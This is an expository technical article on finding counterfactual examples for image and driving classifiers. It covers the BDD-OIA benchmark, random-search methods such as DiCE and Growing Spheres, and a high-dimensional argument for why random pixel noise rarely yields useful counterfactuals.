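# Searching for Counterfactual Examples in Image and Driving Models: From Random Trial and Error to Guided Search

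## Counterfactual examples and the driving models they are used on

A counterfactual example is a slightly changed version of an input on which a trained model gives a different decision. Researchers search for such examples to learn what in the input the original decision depended on. For example, a neural network may classify whether a car can move forward from a photograph taken through its windscreen. If the photograph shows a red traffic light and another car waiting ahead with its brake lights on, the network outputs "stop". *STEEX*, by Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, presents a search method of the same name, which found a small change to the photograph that switches the output to "move forward". The traffic light turns green and the waiting car's brake lights go out, while the layout of the street stays the same. The network under study is called the decision model, the photograph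 is the query image, and "move forward" is the target decision.

A saliency map, the more common kind of explanation for image models, highlights the regions of the photograph that most influenced the decision. Here it would highlight the traffic light, but it would not show whether the red colour mattered or only the presence of a light.

### Four requirements

Counterfactual examples were first used with tables of data rather than images, as Zemni, Chen and colleagues note in *OCTET* (2023), a later search method for road scenes. In *Counterfactual Explanations and How to Find Them*, Guidotti gives the example of a bank customer whose loan application a model has rejected. The model would have approved the loan if the customer had earned $15,000 a year instead of $12,000 and had no other debts at the bank. Formally, Guidotti defines a counterfactual example for a classifier *b* and an input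 *x* as an input *x′* such that *b(x′)* differs from *b(x)* and the difference between *x* and *x′* is minimal.

Most of the difficulty lies in defining "minimal", which Guidotti's survey breaks down into a longer list of desirable properties. Four of them matter most for road images. The changed image must flip the decision (validity) and stay close to the query image (proximity). It should also change few things (sparsity) and look like a photograph someone could have taken (plausibility).

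A counterfactual example can have proximity without sparsity, or the reverse. Dimming a whole photograph by a barely visible amount keeps it close to the original but changes every pixel. Turning one traffic light from red to green changes very few pixels, but by a large amount. The second change is usually more useful to a person trying to understand the model.

A counterfactual image must also be plausible, because an image can flip the decision and stay close to the original without explaining anything. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, point out that when a search inserts an unrealistic artefact, nobody can tell whether the inserted object flipped the decision or the model failed on an image unlike any in its training data. The extreme case is the adversarial perturbation, a change that flips the decision but is too small or too noise-like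 for people to interpret.

Guidotti also lists actionability, which means that the person affected could make the suggested change. A rejected applicant can pay off a debt but cannot become younger. Actionability matters less for a driving model, since the person reading the explanation wants to inspect the model rather than overturn a decision. Changes that nobody could make may even help, because they can expose a bias, as Guidotti notes. No search method in Guidotti's benchmark delivered all the desired properties at once, so some trade-off seems unavoidable.

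### The objective and the units of cost

Many searches turn the requirements into a single number and try to make it small. In the form that Jacob and colleagues give it, with slightly different symbols, the task is

$$\min_{x}\; L_{\text{decision}}(M(x),\,y) \;+\; \lambda\, L_{\text{dist}}(x^{q},\,x)$$

Here *x^q* is the query image, *x* is a candidate image, *M* is the decision model, *M(x)* is its output on the candidate, and *y* is the target decision. The decision loss *L_decision* is large when the output is far from the target; a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability *M* assigns to *y*. The distance *L_dist* grows as the candidate moves away from the query image, and λ sets the weight of this distance.

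Some invented figures show the trade-off between the two terms. Suppose the model gives "move forward" a probability of 0.02 on the query image. The decision loss is then −ln 0.02, about 3.91, and the distance is zero, so the total is 3.91. A candidate with a green light reaches a probability of 0.9 at a distance of 2, so with λ = 0.3 its total is 0.11 + 0.60 = 0.71. A candidate with the whole street repainted reaches 0.99 but lies at a distance of 20, so its total is 6.01. The green-light candidate therefore has the lowest total. With λ = 2, however, its total rises to 4.11, and the minimum is the unchanged query image, which is not a counterfactual example.

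The formula does not guarantee a flip, and researchers have to tune λ. Zemni and colleagues ran their search at several values of λ, and each gave a different balance of realism, closeness and success.

Two of the four requirements, sparsity and plausibility, have no separate term in the formula. The choice of distance can encourage sparsity. Zemni and colleagues chose a sum of absolute differences because it tends to leave most quantities unchanged. Plausibility usually comes from restricting which images *x* can be. For instance, a search can consider only images produced by a generator, a network trained to turn a short code into a realistic image.

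How a search lowers the total depends on its access to the decision model. A black-box search uses only the model's output for each candidate it submits, so it works on any model that accepts images, including one whose owner keeps the internals secret. A white-box search also computes gradients, which show whether a small change to each input value would raise or lower the loss, and how fast. This requires access to the model's weights, and the model must be differentiable.

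Compute is measured in three units. A model query is one run of the decision model on one candidate. A gradient pass is one forward and one backward run through the model. It takes a few times as much compute as a query and gives the gradient for all input values at once. A generator pass is one run of an image generator. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Each step counts as one generator pass, so a single image takes many passes.

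A count of "steps" means little unless the unit is stated. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), for example, compares its own method with gradient-based methods that require hundreds of backward passes. Its method requires one inversion (finding the code that reproduces the query image), one edit of that code, and one full run of the decoder that turns the code back into an image.

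### The standard road-scene test

Jacob and colleagues tested their search on a combination of road images, labels and classifier. Later work reused this combination, and *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) still reports scores on it.

The images come from BDD100K (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 100,000 driving videos, each 40 seconds long, from more than 50,000 rides in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States. Tens of thousands of drivers uploaded the videos. About half were recorded in daytime and half at night, and snow and rain are well represented. For still-image tasks, Yu and colleagues annotated the frame at the tenth second of each video.

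Such recordings show what each driver did, but not what else the driver could have done. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* with a second dataset, BDD-OIA ("object induced actions"). They selected 22,924 five-second clips from BDD100K of crowded scenes with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Crowd workers then marked which of four actions were possible in each clip: move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, turn right. Lane changes count as turns because the videos contain few actual turns. The workers also chose from 21 reasons, such as "traffic light is green".

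Several actions can be possible at once. In *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024), the label [1,1,0,0] means that the car can move forward or slow down. In practice, nearly every clip seems to have exactly one of these two labels. Xu and colleagues count 12,491 cases of "move forward" and 10,432 of "stop or slow down", a total of one fewer than the number of clips.

The workers labelled clips, but models are usually given only the last frame of each. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) obtains 22,835 images this way, with 16,028 for training, 2,259 for validation and 4,548 for testing. Some labels do not fit the last frame. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows a case with the reason "traffic light is green" and no traffic light in view. The light may have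 left the picture by the end of the clip. The counterfactual searches use the action labels and not the reasons, but the visible cause of an action could also be missing from the last frame, and a classifier trained on that label would have to rely on something else.

That classifier is a DenseNet121, a widely used image-recognition network with 121 layers. It returns a separate yes or no for each action. Jacob and colleagues explained only its "move forward" output, so "stop" in their examples means that the model classifies moving forward as impossible. Zemni and colleagues used the same network and also explained its outputs for stopping, turning left and turning right. Jeanneret and colleagues reused the weights from Jacob and colleagues to keep the comparison fair.

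The classifier was trained on BDD-OIA, which shows busier streets than BDD100K, where most of the query images come from. Xu and colleagues count 8.0 pedestrians per image in BDD-OIA and 1.2 in BDD100K. Jeanneret and colleagues, and later Guo and colleagues, report results on query images from both datasets.

Before the test, researchers shrink every image to 512 by 256 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the decision model receives

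$$512 \times 256 \times 3 = 393{,}216$$

input values, any of which a search could change. The original frames, at 1280 by 720 pixels, hold about seven times as many. The 128-by-128 face portraits on which many counterfactual methods started hold 49,152, an eighth of the road image.

This classifier is far simpler than the driving systems of 2026. It receives one small still image and returns four yes-or-no answers. It has no access to speed, motion, a map or earlier events, and it does not control a vehicle. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) already describes vehicles that combine cameras with radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and that divide the work into perception, localisation, planning and control. Finding a weakness in the DenseNet121 therefore does not establish that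 a commercial vehicle has the same weakness, which would take a separate investigation.

The test is still useful for comparing searches because everyone can run the same model, and a single street scene offers far more ways to flip a decision than a face portrait with a smile to remove. A search can change the lights, the road markings, the car in front, or the visibility.

### How papers score the results

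Flip rate, which Jacob and colleagues and Zemni and colleagues call success rate, is the share of attempts that end with the target decision.

Two scores measure realism. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures the distance between the features a standard recognition network extracts from the counterfactual examples and those it extracts from a set of real photographs, so lower is better. Jeanneret and colleagues introduced sFID, which splits the photographs into two groups, makes counterfactual examples from one, compares them with the other and averages the results over ten such splits, so that pixels the search left unchanged do not artificially improve the score.

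LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) and SimSiam similarity (S³) measure how close a counterfactual example is to the query image. LPIPS compares the activations that the two images produce in an image-recognition network, and lower values mean closer images. S³ compares the encodings of the two images from an encoder trained without labels, and a value of 1 means that the encodings point in the same direction.

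COUT (counterfactual transition) measures how the model's scores change as the query image turns step by step into the counterfactual example. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) defines it as the area under the score curve for the target decision minus the area under the curve for the original decision. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a high value means that sparse changes are enough to flip the decision.

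## Trial and error: random changes until the decision flips

The simplest way to find a counterfactual example is to change the input at random until the decision model's output flips. Dandl and Molnar, in the chapter on counterfactuals in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this approach "simple and naive". It can be written as six steps:

1. Copy the original input.
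2. Replace randomly chosen values in the copy with random permitted values.
3. Run the decision model on the copy, which costs one model query.
4. If the output is the target decision, keep the copy and record its distance from the original.
5. Go back to step 1 until the budget of queries runs out.
6. Return the closest copy among those kept, or report a failure if there are none.

Dandl and Molnar describe a shorter version that stops at the first flip. Continuing costs more queries but often gives a closer example.

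### A worked example

Dandl and Molnar illustrate the idea with Anna, who trains a model to predict what rent she can charge for her apartment. The model predicts 900 euros, but she had expected at least 1,000. An extra 15 square metres would raise the prediction enough, but she cannot enlarge the apartment. She tries changes she can make and finds that allowing pets and installing better-insulated windows would bring the prediction to 1,000 euros.

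With some invented amounts, the search is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose that in Anna's model allowing pets adds 45 euros, better windows add 60 and a built-in kitchen adds 30. Replacing the carpet adds 10 euros for laminate or 35 for parquet. The fifth feature, size, stays fixed. The target decision is "1,000 euros or more", and the distance is the number of features changed. For each candidate, the search draws a random setting for each of the four free features, with the current setting among the options. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 equally likely combinations. Six draws might look like this:

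| Candidate | Pets | Windows | Kitchen | Floor | Predicted rent (euros) | Features changed | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | standard | yes | parquet | 965 | 2 | no |
| 2 | yes | standard | yes | parquet | 1,010 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | yes | standard | no | laminate | 955 | 2 | no |
| 4 | yes | better | yes | laminate | 1,045 | 4 | yes |
| 5 | no | better | no | parquet | 995 | 2 | no |
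| 6 | yes | better | no | carpet | 1,005 | 2 | yes |

A search that stops at the first flip returns candidate 2, with three changes. The six-step version returns candidate 6, with two changes. No closer example exists, because no single change adds 100 euros.

Undoing changes after a flip can also bring an example closer. In candidate 4, putting the carpet back lowers the rent to 1,035 euros, and leaving out the kitchen lowers it to 1,005, which gives candidate 6. Anna cannot improve candidate 2 this way, because undoing any one of its three changes lowers the rent below 1,000.

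### The expected number of queries

Let *p* be the chance that one random candidate flips the decision, and let *E* be the average number of queries up to and including the first flip. The search always spends one query. With probability 1 − *p* that query fails, and the search is back where it started, because it carries nothing over from a failed try. Therefore

$$E = 1 + (1-p)\,E, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E = \frac{1}{p}$$

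An unlucky search can take much longer than the average. The chance that *n* candidates in a row all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence of at least one flip, this chance must be at most 0.05, which requires

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation holds for small *p*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is then close to −*p*.

In the rent example, 9 of the 24 combinations reach 1,000 euros, so *p* is 0.375. Only one of those 9 is the closest example, so finding it takes about nine times as many queries as finding any flip.

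| Chance per candidate | Average queries | Queries for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 24 (any flip in the rent example) | 2.7 | 7 |
| 1 in 24 (the closest flip in the rent example) | 24 | 71 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 29,956 |

The formula also helps to interpret a failed search. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, *p* is probably below 0.003, but a counterfactual example may still exist.

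In *PACE*, Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (2026) measured how many candidates random search tried on a real model, a small neural network that predicts from age, sex, education, occupation and weekly working hours whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Random search flipped the decision for 77.8% of 1,000 people, after 31.4 candidates on average. If *p* were the same for everyone, that average would put it at about 3%, but *p* varies from person to person. For the other 22.2% of people, the search stopped without finding a flip. The average seems to leave them out, so it understates how hard the search was.

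### The random sampler in DiCE

DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) is an open-source library for finding counterfactual examples in tables of data. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) released it with *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, a paper about a gradient-based search. The library also contains a random sampler, and its source code shows how the sampler differs from the six steps above.

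The sampler first fills a table with random rows, 1,000 by default, drawing each feature independently. For a numeric feature such as age, every value in the permitted range is equally likely, and by default the range comes from the training data. For a categorical feature such as occupation, every permitted option is equally likely.

Next, the sampler makes 1,000 copies of the original input. In the first round, it picks one feature at random in each copy, overwrites it with the value from the matching random row, and runs the decision model on all the copies. It keeps every copy for which the target decision has a probability of at least 0.5, the default stopping threshold. In the second round, it again overwrites one random feature in each copy, so most copies now differ from the original in two features. Some are unchanged from the first round because the sampler picked the same feature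 and wrote the same value again. With eight features, this wastes about one in eight of the second round's queries.

The sampler runs until it has collected as many flips as the user asked for, or until it has completed one round for each feature that may vary. If two or more features may vary, it runs at least two rounds. An input with eight features therefore takes between 2,000 and 8,000 queries, even if the first candidate flips the decision.

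If the sampler finds more flips than the user asked for, it returns a random selection of them without looking for the closest. DiCE has settings that weight proximity, sparsity and diversity, but according to the documentation in its shared code, the random method ignores all three. The method's only built-in preference for sparse examples is that it tries single changes first.

A separate step then tries to undo unnecessary changes. Mothilal and colleagues designed it for their gradient-based search, and the random sampler uses it too. The code, in a module called *explainer base*, takes the numerical features of each counterfactual example one at a time and moves them back towards their original values in the smallest possible increments. It queries the model after every increment and stops just before the decision would revert. Users can choose a binary search instead, which first tries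 to restore the original value and, if that fails, repeatedly halves the remaining interval.

This step only applies to small changes. The limit for each feature is the smaller of two figures from the training data: the median distance of the values from their median, and the 10th percentile of those distances. A random draw from the full range of ages rarely lands that close to the person's real age. The step also never restores a category, so it could not have removed the unnecessary kitchen and laminate floor from candidate 4 in the rent example.

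The DiCE tutorial demonstrates the sampler on a dataset that describes each person by eight features. A random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000. The query is a married 29-year-old woman with a high-school diploma and a blue-collar job in the private sector, and the model predicts that she does not. After about half a second, the sampler returned two counterfactual examples. She works for the government in both, but is single in one and has an associate degree in the other.

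The same tutorial incidentally shows how many useless changes remain. Its code passes only the six categorical features to the random forest, so age and working hours cannot affect the prediction. Yet when the sampler generated examples for 20 people, 20% of the examples changed age and 19% changed working hours. A reader who did not know how the model was built could easily conclude that it used both features.

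### Growing Spheres

Growing Spheres, from Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, also relies on random candidates but controls how far they lie from the original. It is meant for users who have neither the training data nor any information about the classifier. Laugel and colleagues define the cost of a candidate *e* for an input *x* as

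$$c(x,e) = \lVert x-e\rVert_2 + \gamma\,\lVert x-e\rVert_0$$

The first term is the straight-line distance between the two inputs. The second is the number of features that differ, weighted by γ. Minimising both at once is difficult when only the classifier's outputs are available, so the algorithm minimises the distance first and then the number of changed features.

The first stage starts from numerical features that all have the same scale:

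1. Draw *n* random points inside a small ball of radius η around the input, and query the classifier on all of them.
2. If any point flips the decision, the ball may already reach past the nearest boundary. Halve η and draw again, until no point in the ball flips.
3. Move outwards to a shell, the space between two spheres around the input, with thickness η. Draw *n* points in it, each with a random direction and a random distance within the shell.
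4. If none of them flips, move to the next shell outwards and repeat.
5. At the first shell that contains a flip, return the flipped point closest to the input.

This point usually differs from the input in every feature, because a random direction has some component along each of them. The second stage therefore resets features to their original values one at a time, from the smallest change to the largest, and queries the classifier after each reset. It stops when a reset reverts the decision and returns the version before that reset.

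For example, suppose the first stage has changed four features by +0.30, −0.02, +0.11 and +0.01. The algorithm resets the fourth feature and then the second, and the decision stays flipped. Resetting the third brings back the original decision, so the result keeps the changes of +0.30 and +0.11. Resetting the smallest changes first is a rule of thumb, which Laugel and colleagues call naive. A small change can matter more than a large one, and the algorithm never checks whether it could have reset the first feature and kept the third.

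Laugel and colleagues used 10,000 points per shell and a shell thickness of 0.001. With these settings, reaching a boundary at a distance of 0.1 takes about 100 shells and a million queries. Thicker shells would require fewer queries but make the search less precise. The search can also miss a flip inside a shell. By the 3/*p* rule, 10,000 points have a 95% chance of hitting a region only if it fills at least 0.03% of the shell.

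In the first experiment, a random forest predicted from 58 features whether an online news article would be shared more than 1,400 times. The model classed one article as unpopular, and two changes would flip the decision. The least popular article it referred to needed 2,016 more shares, and the average share count of the most-shared article for each of its keywords had to rise by 913. Across 11,893 test articles, no counterfactual example changed more than 17 features, and 80% changed nine or fewer.

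The second experiment used images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each, and a classifier that distinguished eights from nines. Flipping the decision never required changing more than 62 pixels. Many of the changed pixels were at the bottom left, where closing the loop turns a nine into an eight. Others, such as those at the top right, had no obvious meaning. The resulting images were also not proper digits. Laugel and colleagues write that a person would probably still recognise one supposed eight as a noisy version of the original nine. They accept such images because they aim to explain the classifier, whether or not its decisions make sense. But a user then has to work out which of the changed pixels are meaningful.

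### Strengths and weaknesses

Random search treats the model as a black box, so it also works on models without gradients, such as random forests. Dandl and Molnar point out that black-box methods work through a web interface and even on a system of handwritten rules.

Trial and error is also easy to run in parallel because no candidate depends on the result of another. A thousand processors could test a thousand candidates at once, whereas a gradient-based search has to finish each step before starting the next.

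Repeated runs tend to find different examples, which can show several ways to flip the same decision. But random search doesn't guarantee this variety. In the DiCE tutorial, both examples changed the woman's job to a government job.

The tries are independent, which makes them easy to run in parallel but also means that failed tries don't guide later ones. Candidate 5 in the rent example came within five euros of the target, but the next draw was no more likely to land nearby. Hill-climbing and genetic searches use such near misses to choose what to try next. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) chose DiCE's genetic algorithm over its random sampler because the genetic algorithm performed substantially better in preliminary experiments. Random sampling is still used as a baseline, for example in *CounterFlowNet* (2026).

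The closest flip found may not be the closest one that exists. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) measured the gap with a method they developed to compute the exact closest counterfactual example for a random forest. On five datasets, the examples from DiCE were on average between 1.0 and 4.8 times as far away as the closest possible one, and DiCE found no example for 1.0% to 16.6% of inputs. Khouna and colleagues describe the version of DiCE they ran only as gradient-free and sampling-based, so these figures may not come from the random sampler.

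The most serious weakness of random search is that it produces implausible examples. Drawing each feature independently ignores how features go together, and Mothilal and colleagues warn that this can produce a person who has a higher degree but is younger than the original. In the income test by Iakovets and colleagues, only 2.7% of the examples from random search obeyed a set of common-sense rules. The rules kept age and sex fixed, allowed education to change by one level and working hours by at most ten, and limited occupation changes to a list of realistic moves.

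A random search can follow such rules if it draws only from the permitted candidates. Iakovets and colleagues tried this on 200 people, with up to two changed features and 500 candidates per person. Random search flipped the decision for 29.5% of them, the same share as a systematic search through all permitted candidates. This rate is much lower than in the unrestricted test, which suggests that most of the flips in that test depended on unrealistic changes.

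When the rules permitted an average of 57 candidates per person, random search and systematic search each flipped 24.0% of decisions. When Iakovets and colleagues loosened the rules to permit an average of 703 candidates and limited random search to 80 of them, it flipped 66.7% of decisions, while systematic search flipped 76.7%. A road image with 393,216 input values allows far more than 703 candidates.

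## Why random changes fail on a road image

Random changes to the pixels of a road image almost never produce a useful counterfactual example. Nearly every random direction runs almost parallel to the model's decision boundary, so noise flips the decision only when it is strong enough to ruin the image. Random pixels also almost never form objects, so they are very unlikely to produce a change that a person could understand, such as a traffic light turning green.

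### A flat decision boundary

One can treat an image with *d* colour values as a point in a space with *d* dimensions. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the model's decision changes. The simplest boundary is flat. It belongs to a linear classifier, which multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + b$$

Suppose the classifier outputs "stop" when *f(x)* is negative and "move forward" otherwise, and it outputs "stop" for the query image *x^q*. The shortest path from *x^q* to the boundary follows the direction of the weights *w*. Let *u* be the unit vector in that direction, and let *r* = |*f(x^q)*| / ‖*w*‖ be the distance to the boundary.

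Now take a random step of length *L* in a direction *v*, where *v* also has length 1 and all directions are equally likely. Only the part of the step that runs along *u* brings the image closer to the boundary. The decision flips when

$$L\,(v\cdot u) \;\ge\; r$$

If we choose the axes so that *u* lies along the first one, *v·u* is the first coordinate of *v*. The squares of *v*'s *d* coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/*d*. The typical size of *v·u* is therefore 1/√*d*, and a typical step must be about *r*√*d* long to reach the boundary. Half of all directions lead away from the boundary and never reach it.

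The value of *r*√*d* is only 2.8*r* for a table with eight numerical features, but it is 28*r* for a handwritten digit with 784 pixels and 627*r* for a road image with 393,216 colour values.

### The numbers for a road image

A step of length *L* changes each colour value by about *L*/√*d*, which equals *r* when *L* = *r*√*d*. Noise that flips the decision therefore has a standard deviation of about *r* on every colour value in the image.

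In an invented example where colour values run from 0 to 1 and the nearest flip is at a distance of *r* = 0.5, that flip could consist of changing every value by 0.0008. This is a fifth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image, too small for anyone to see. Random noise would instead need a standard deviation of 0.5, half the full range. In a mid-grey part of the picture, this would push nearly a third of the values below black or above full brightness.

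Weaker noise can also flip the decision if the search draws an unusually good direction. With this many dimensions, *v·u* follows almost exactly a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√*d*, which determines the chance that a random step of a given length flips the decision. The average number of queries is again one divided by that chance.

| Step length | Noise per colour value, for *r* = 0.5 (in levels out of 255) | Chance of a flip | Average queries | Time at 1,000 queries a second |
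|---|---|---|---|---|
| 627*r* | 128 | 16% | 6 | under 0.01 seconds |
| 200*r* | 41 | 0.09% | 1,200 | 1 second |
| 100*r* | 20 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.5 billion | 64 days |
| 50*r* | 10 | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ | 5 × 10³⁵ | 10²⁵ years |
| 10*r* | 2 | below 10⁻⁸⁵⁰ | above 10⁸⁵⁰ | above 10⁸³⁹ years |

The figure in the last row follows from a bound on random directions. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) uses this bound to prove the √*d* rule for linear classifiers. A step of 10*r* flips the decision only if *v·u* is at least 63 standard deviations above its average. A search running 1,000 queries a second makes about 3 × 10¹⁰ queries a year, so no realistic amount of computing would make a flip likely.

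The table also shows that random search can flip the decision quickly if heavy noise is acceptable. At 200*r* it takes about a second, but the resulting image is 200 times as far from the original as the nearest flip and has heavy noise all over it. Halving that noise takes almost five million times as many queries.

Growing Spheres searches outwards in thin shells and has the same limit. With Laugel and colleagues' settings and *r* = 0.5, it would find its first flip at about 120*r*, after roughly 600 million queries.

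A smaller *r* makes the noise weaker but no more informative. If *r* were 0.05, a step of 200*r* would change each value by only about four levels. The search would then quickly find a change that flips the model's output but that people can hardly see, which is an adversarial perturbation.

### Curved boundaries

The decision boundary of a neural network is curved, which could help or hurt a random search. A random step reaches the target region sooner if the region bends around the query image, but most random directions miss the region if it is small and isolated.

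Fawzi and colleagues proved that the √*d* rule still holds if the boundary is smooth and curves only slightly. To measure curvature, they take each point on the boundary and find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls. A flat boundary has room for balls of any size, so κ is 0, while a spherical boundary of radius *R* has κ = 1/*R*.

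The theorem covers more than single random directions. It allows a search to pick *m* random directions and then find the smallest flip that any combination of them can produce. Let *r_S* be the size of that flip. For two classes, with probability above 1 − 4δ,

$$(1-0.625\,a)\sqrt{\zeta_1\frac{d}{m}}\;\le\;\frac{r_S}{r}\;\le\;(1+2.25\,a)\sqrt{\zeta_2\frac{d}{m}},\qquad a=\zeta_2\,\kappa\,r\,\frac{d}{m}\;\le\;0.2$$

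The numbers ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend only on *m* and the chosen δ. The condition *a* ≤ 0.2 sets the limit on curvature.

For a single random direction (*m* = 1), the rule is again *r*√*d*, but the bounds are wide. For a road image and δ = 0.05, the theorem implies that the first flip lies between 170*r* and 30,000*r* along at least 80% of random lines through the query image.

With the same δ, the curvature condition now requires the smallest ball to have a radius of at least two billion times *r*. For *r* = 0.5, that is about a billion, while the two most distant images in the space, all black and all white, are only 627 apart. The proof therefore covers single random directions only if the boundary is practically flat.

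With more directions, the condition is easier to meet and the margins shrink. With about 250 directions or more, ζ₁ and ζ₂ lie between 0.8 and 1.3. Fawzi and colleagues estimated the curvature from flat slices through one classifier's boundaries. Their estimate met the condition when *m* was a thousandth of *d*, but they note that slices do not measure κ itself.

The experimental support is stronger. Fawzi and colleagues tested four combinations of network and image collection, with 1,000 images each. For each image, they computed the smallest change that flipped the network's label, first using any direction and then using only a random set of *m* directions. Even when *m* was only a hundredth of *d*, the ratio of the second to the first averaged just 4% to 10% above the predicted √(*d*/*m*).

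They also show a photograph of a cauliflower that a network misclassifies as an artichoke after three kinds of change. The random noise is visible, a combination of ten random directions is much less so, and the smallest possible change is invisible. None of the tests involved a driving model. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the same √*d* scaling for linear classifiers under two common kinds of noise and found that the resulting bounds accurately predicted the behaviour of deep image classifiers.

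### How much noise driving models tolerate

The best recent measurements come from much larger models than the DenseNet121 in the standard road-scene test. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which plan a car's path and are built on a language model that can read images. They used 12,146 recorded scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark. Each model plans the next four seconds of driving, and a score from 0 to 100 combines safety, progress and comfort. They added random noise to every camera image before the model received it.

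| Model | Score without noise | Noise of 25 levels out of 255 | Noise of 50 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 90.71 | 89.44 | 87.76 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.35 | 89.35 | 87.71 |
| OneVL | 88.93 | 88.09 | 84.82 |
| DriveBase+ | 91.27 | 90.72 | 89.95 |

Noise of 25 levels, a tenth of the full range, is easy to see, yet it lowered these models' scores by no more than 1.3 points. Strong blur had a much larger effect, reducing ReCogDrive-2B's score to 80.66.

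A model can also withstand noise because it hardly uses the camera. Fu and colleagues give the example of NoRD, which at an early training stage scored 76.57 without noise and 76.60 with it. This does not explain the result for DriveBase+, which lost 38 points when they replaced every camera image with plain grey. Its training included blurred and darkened images but no noisy ones.

These scores are averages and do not measure how often a model's output flips. A model may plan a different path in a noisy scene and still get the same score. The results are consistent with the √*d* argument but do not test it directly.

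Some other driving models are more sensitive to noise. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, applied very strong noise to six models and compared the planned paths with the recorded ones. UniAD's average error rose from 0.94 to 1.38 metres, and the share of its plans that led to a collision rose from 0.29% to 0.95%. CoIRL-AD's average error rose only from 0.63 to 0.65 metres.

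Noise can even flip a decision almost every time. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026) tested networks that check whether a driver's eyes are open. Under mild noise, MobileNetV3-Large and ShuffleNetV2 classified every open eye as closed. A flat boundary cannot produce this result, because noise that averages to zero would flip any one image less than half the time. Their boundaries must therefore curve strongly, which breaks the theorem's condition. A random search would find flips immediately, but they would only show that the network classifies grainy pictures as closed eyes.

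### Random pixels do not form objects

The second reason is that random values would not form an object, even if the search changed exactly the right pixels. This is true whatever the shape of the boundary.

Suppose a distant traffic light fills 10 by 10 pixels, or 300 colour values. The search draws each value at random between 0 and 1, and the result counts as a green light if every value lies within 0.1 of a given picture of one. Each value then has a chance of at most 0.2, so the chance for the whole patch is at most

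$$0.2^{300} \approx 2\times 10^{-210}$$

Allowing an error of 0.25 instead of 0.1 raises the chance only to about 10⁻⁹⁰.

Many different pictures would pass for a green light, so this estimate uses a much looser test that checks only the patch's average colour. The average of 100 random values is almost always close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.03. This applies to red, green and blue alike, so the patch looks grey from a distance. The chance that its average green value reaches even 0.8 is below 10⁻²⁶. At 1,000 queries a second, the search would take more than 10¹⁵ years on average to find one such patch, and most of these patches would still not look like a traffic light.

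### Changing blocks instead of pixels

An obvious remedy is to change whole blocks of pixels together. A 16 by 8 grid divides the road image into 128 blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. If the search applies one colour shift to each block, there are only 128 × 3 = 384 values to choose, one for each colour channel in each block.

With 384 values, √*d* shrinks from 627 to about 20. But the search can now make only block-shaped changes, and the nearest flip among those may lie much farther away than *r*. If the decision depends on fine detail that has no relation to the blocks, the result for random sets of directions gives a good estimate. The nearest block-shaped flip then lies at about

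$$r\sqrt{\frac{393{,}216}{384}} = 32\,r$$

A random search among the blocks needs steps about 20 times as long as the distance to the nearest flip that block changes can reach. That is 627*r* again, so using blocks gives no improvement. In the best case, the decision depends only on the average colour of each block, so the nearest flip is still at *r* and steps of 20*r* are enough.

Driving models probably differ in how close they come to the best case. Fu and colleagues also tested a very coarse change, halving the brightness of every image. ReCogDrive-2B lost only 0.5 points from this, less than it lost from noise of 25 levels. Another model, AutoVLA, lost 9.1 points from the darker images and 2.5 from the noise.

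A more basic problem with coarse blocks is that they can't change a small object without changing its surroundings. The distant traffic light covers less than a tenth of a 32-by-32 block, so a search that turns the block green also turns the area around the light green.

Smaller blocks can isolate the light, but the search again needs a very large number of queries. Blocks of 4 by 4 pixels are about the size of a single lamp in the distant light, and the image has 8,192 of them. Suppose the search changes one random block to a random colour, and each of the three colour values has a 0.2 chance of being close enough. It needs about a million queries to hit the right lamp with the right colour, or 17 minutes at 1,000 queries a second. Switching the red lamp off and the green lamp on requires two correct blocks at once, which takes about 5 × 10¹¹ queries, or 17 years, even if the blocks line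 up with the lamps.

What to vary therefore matters far more than the number of tries. If a search varied only the colours of three traffic lights, each red, amber or green, it would have 27 candidates and could test them all in a fraction of a second.

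## Guided search over pixels, with and without gradients

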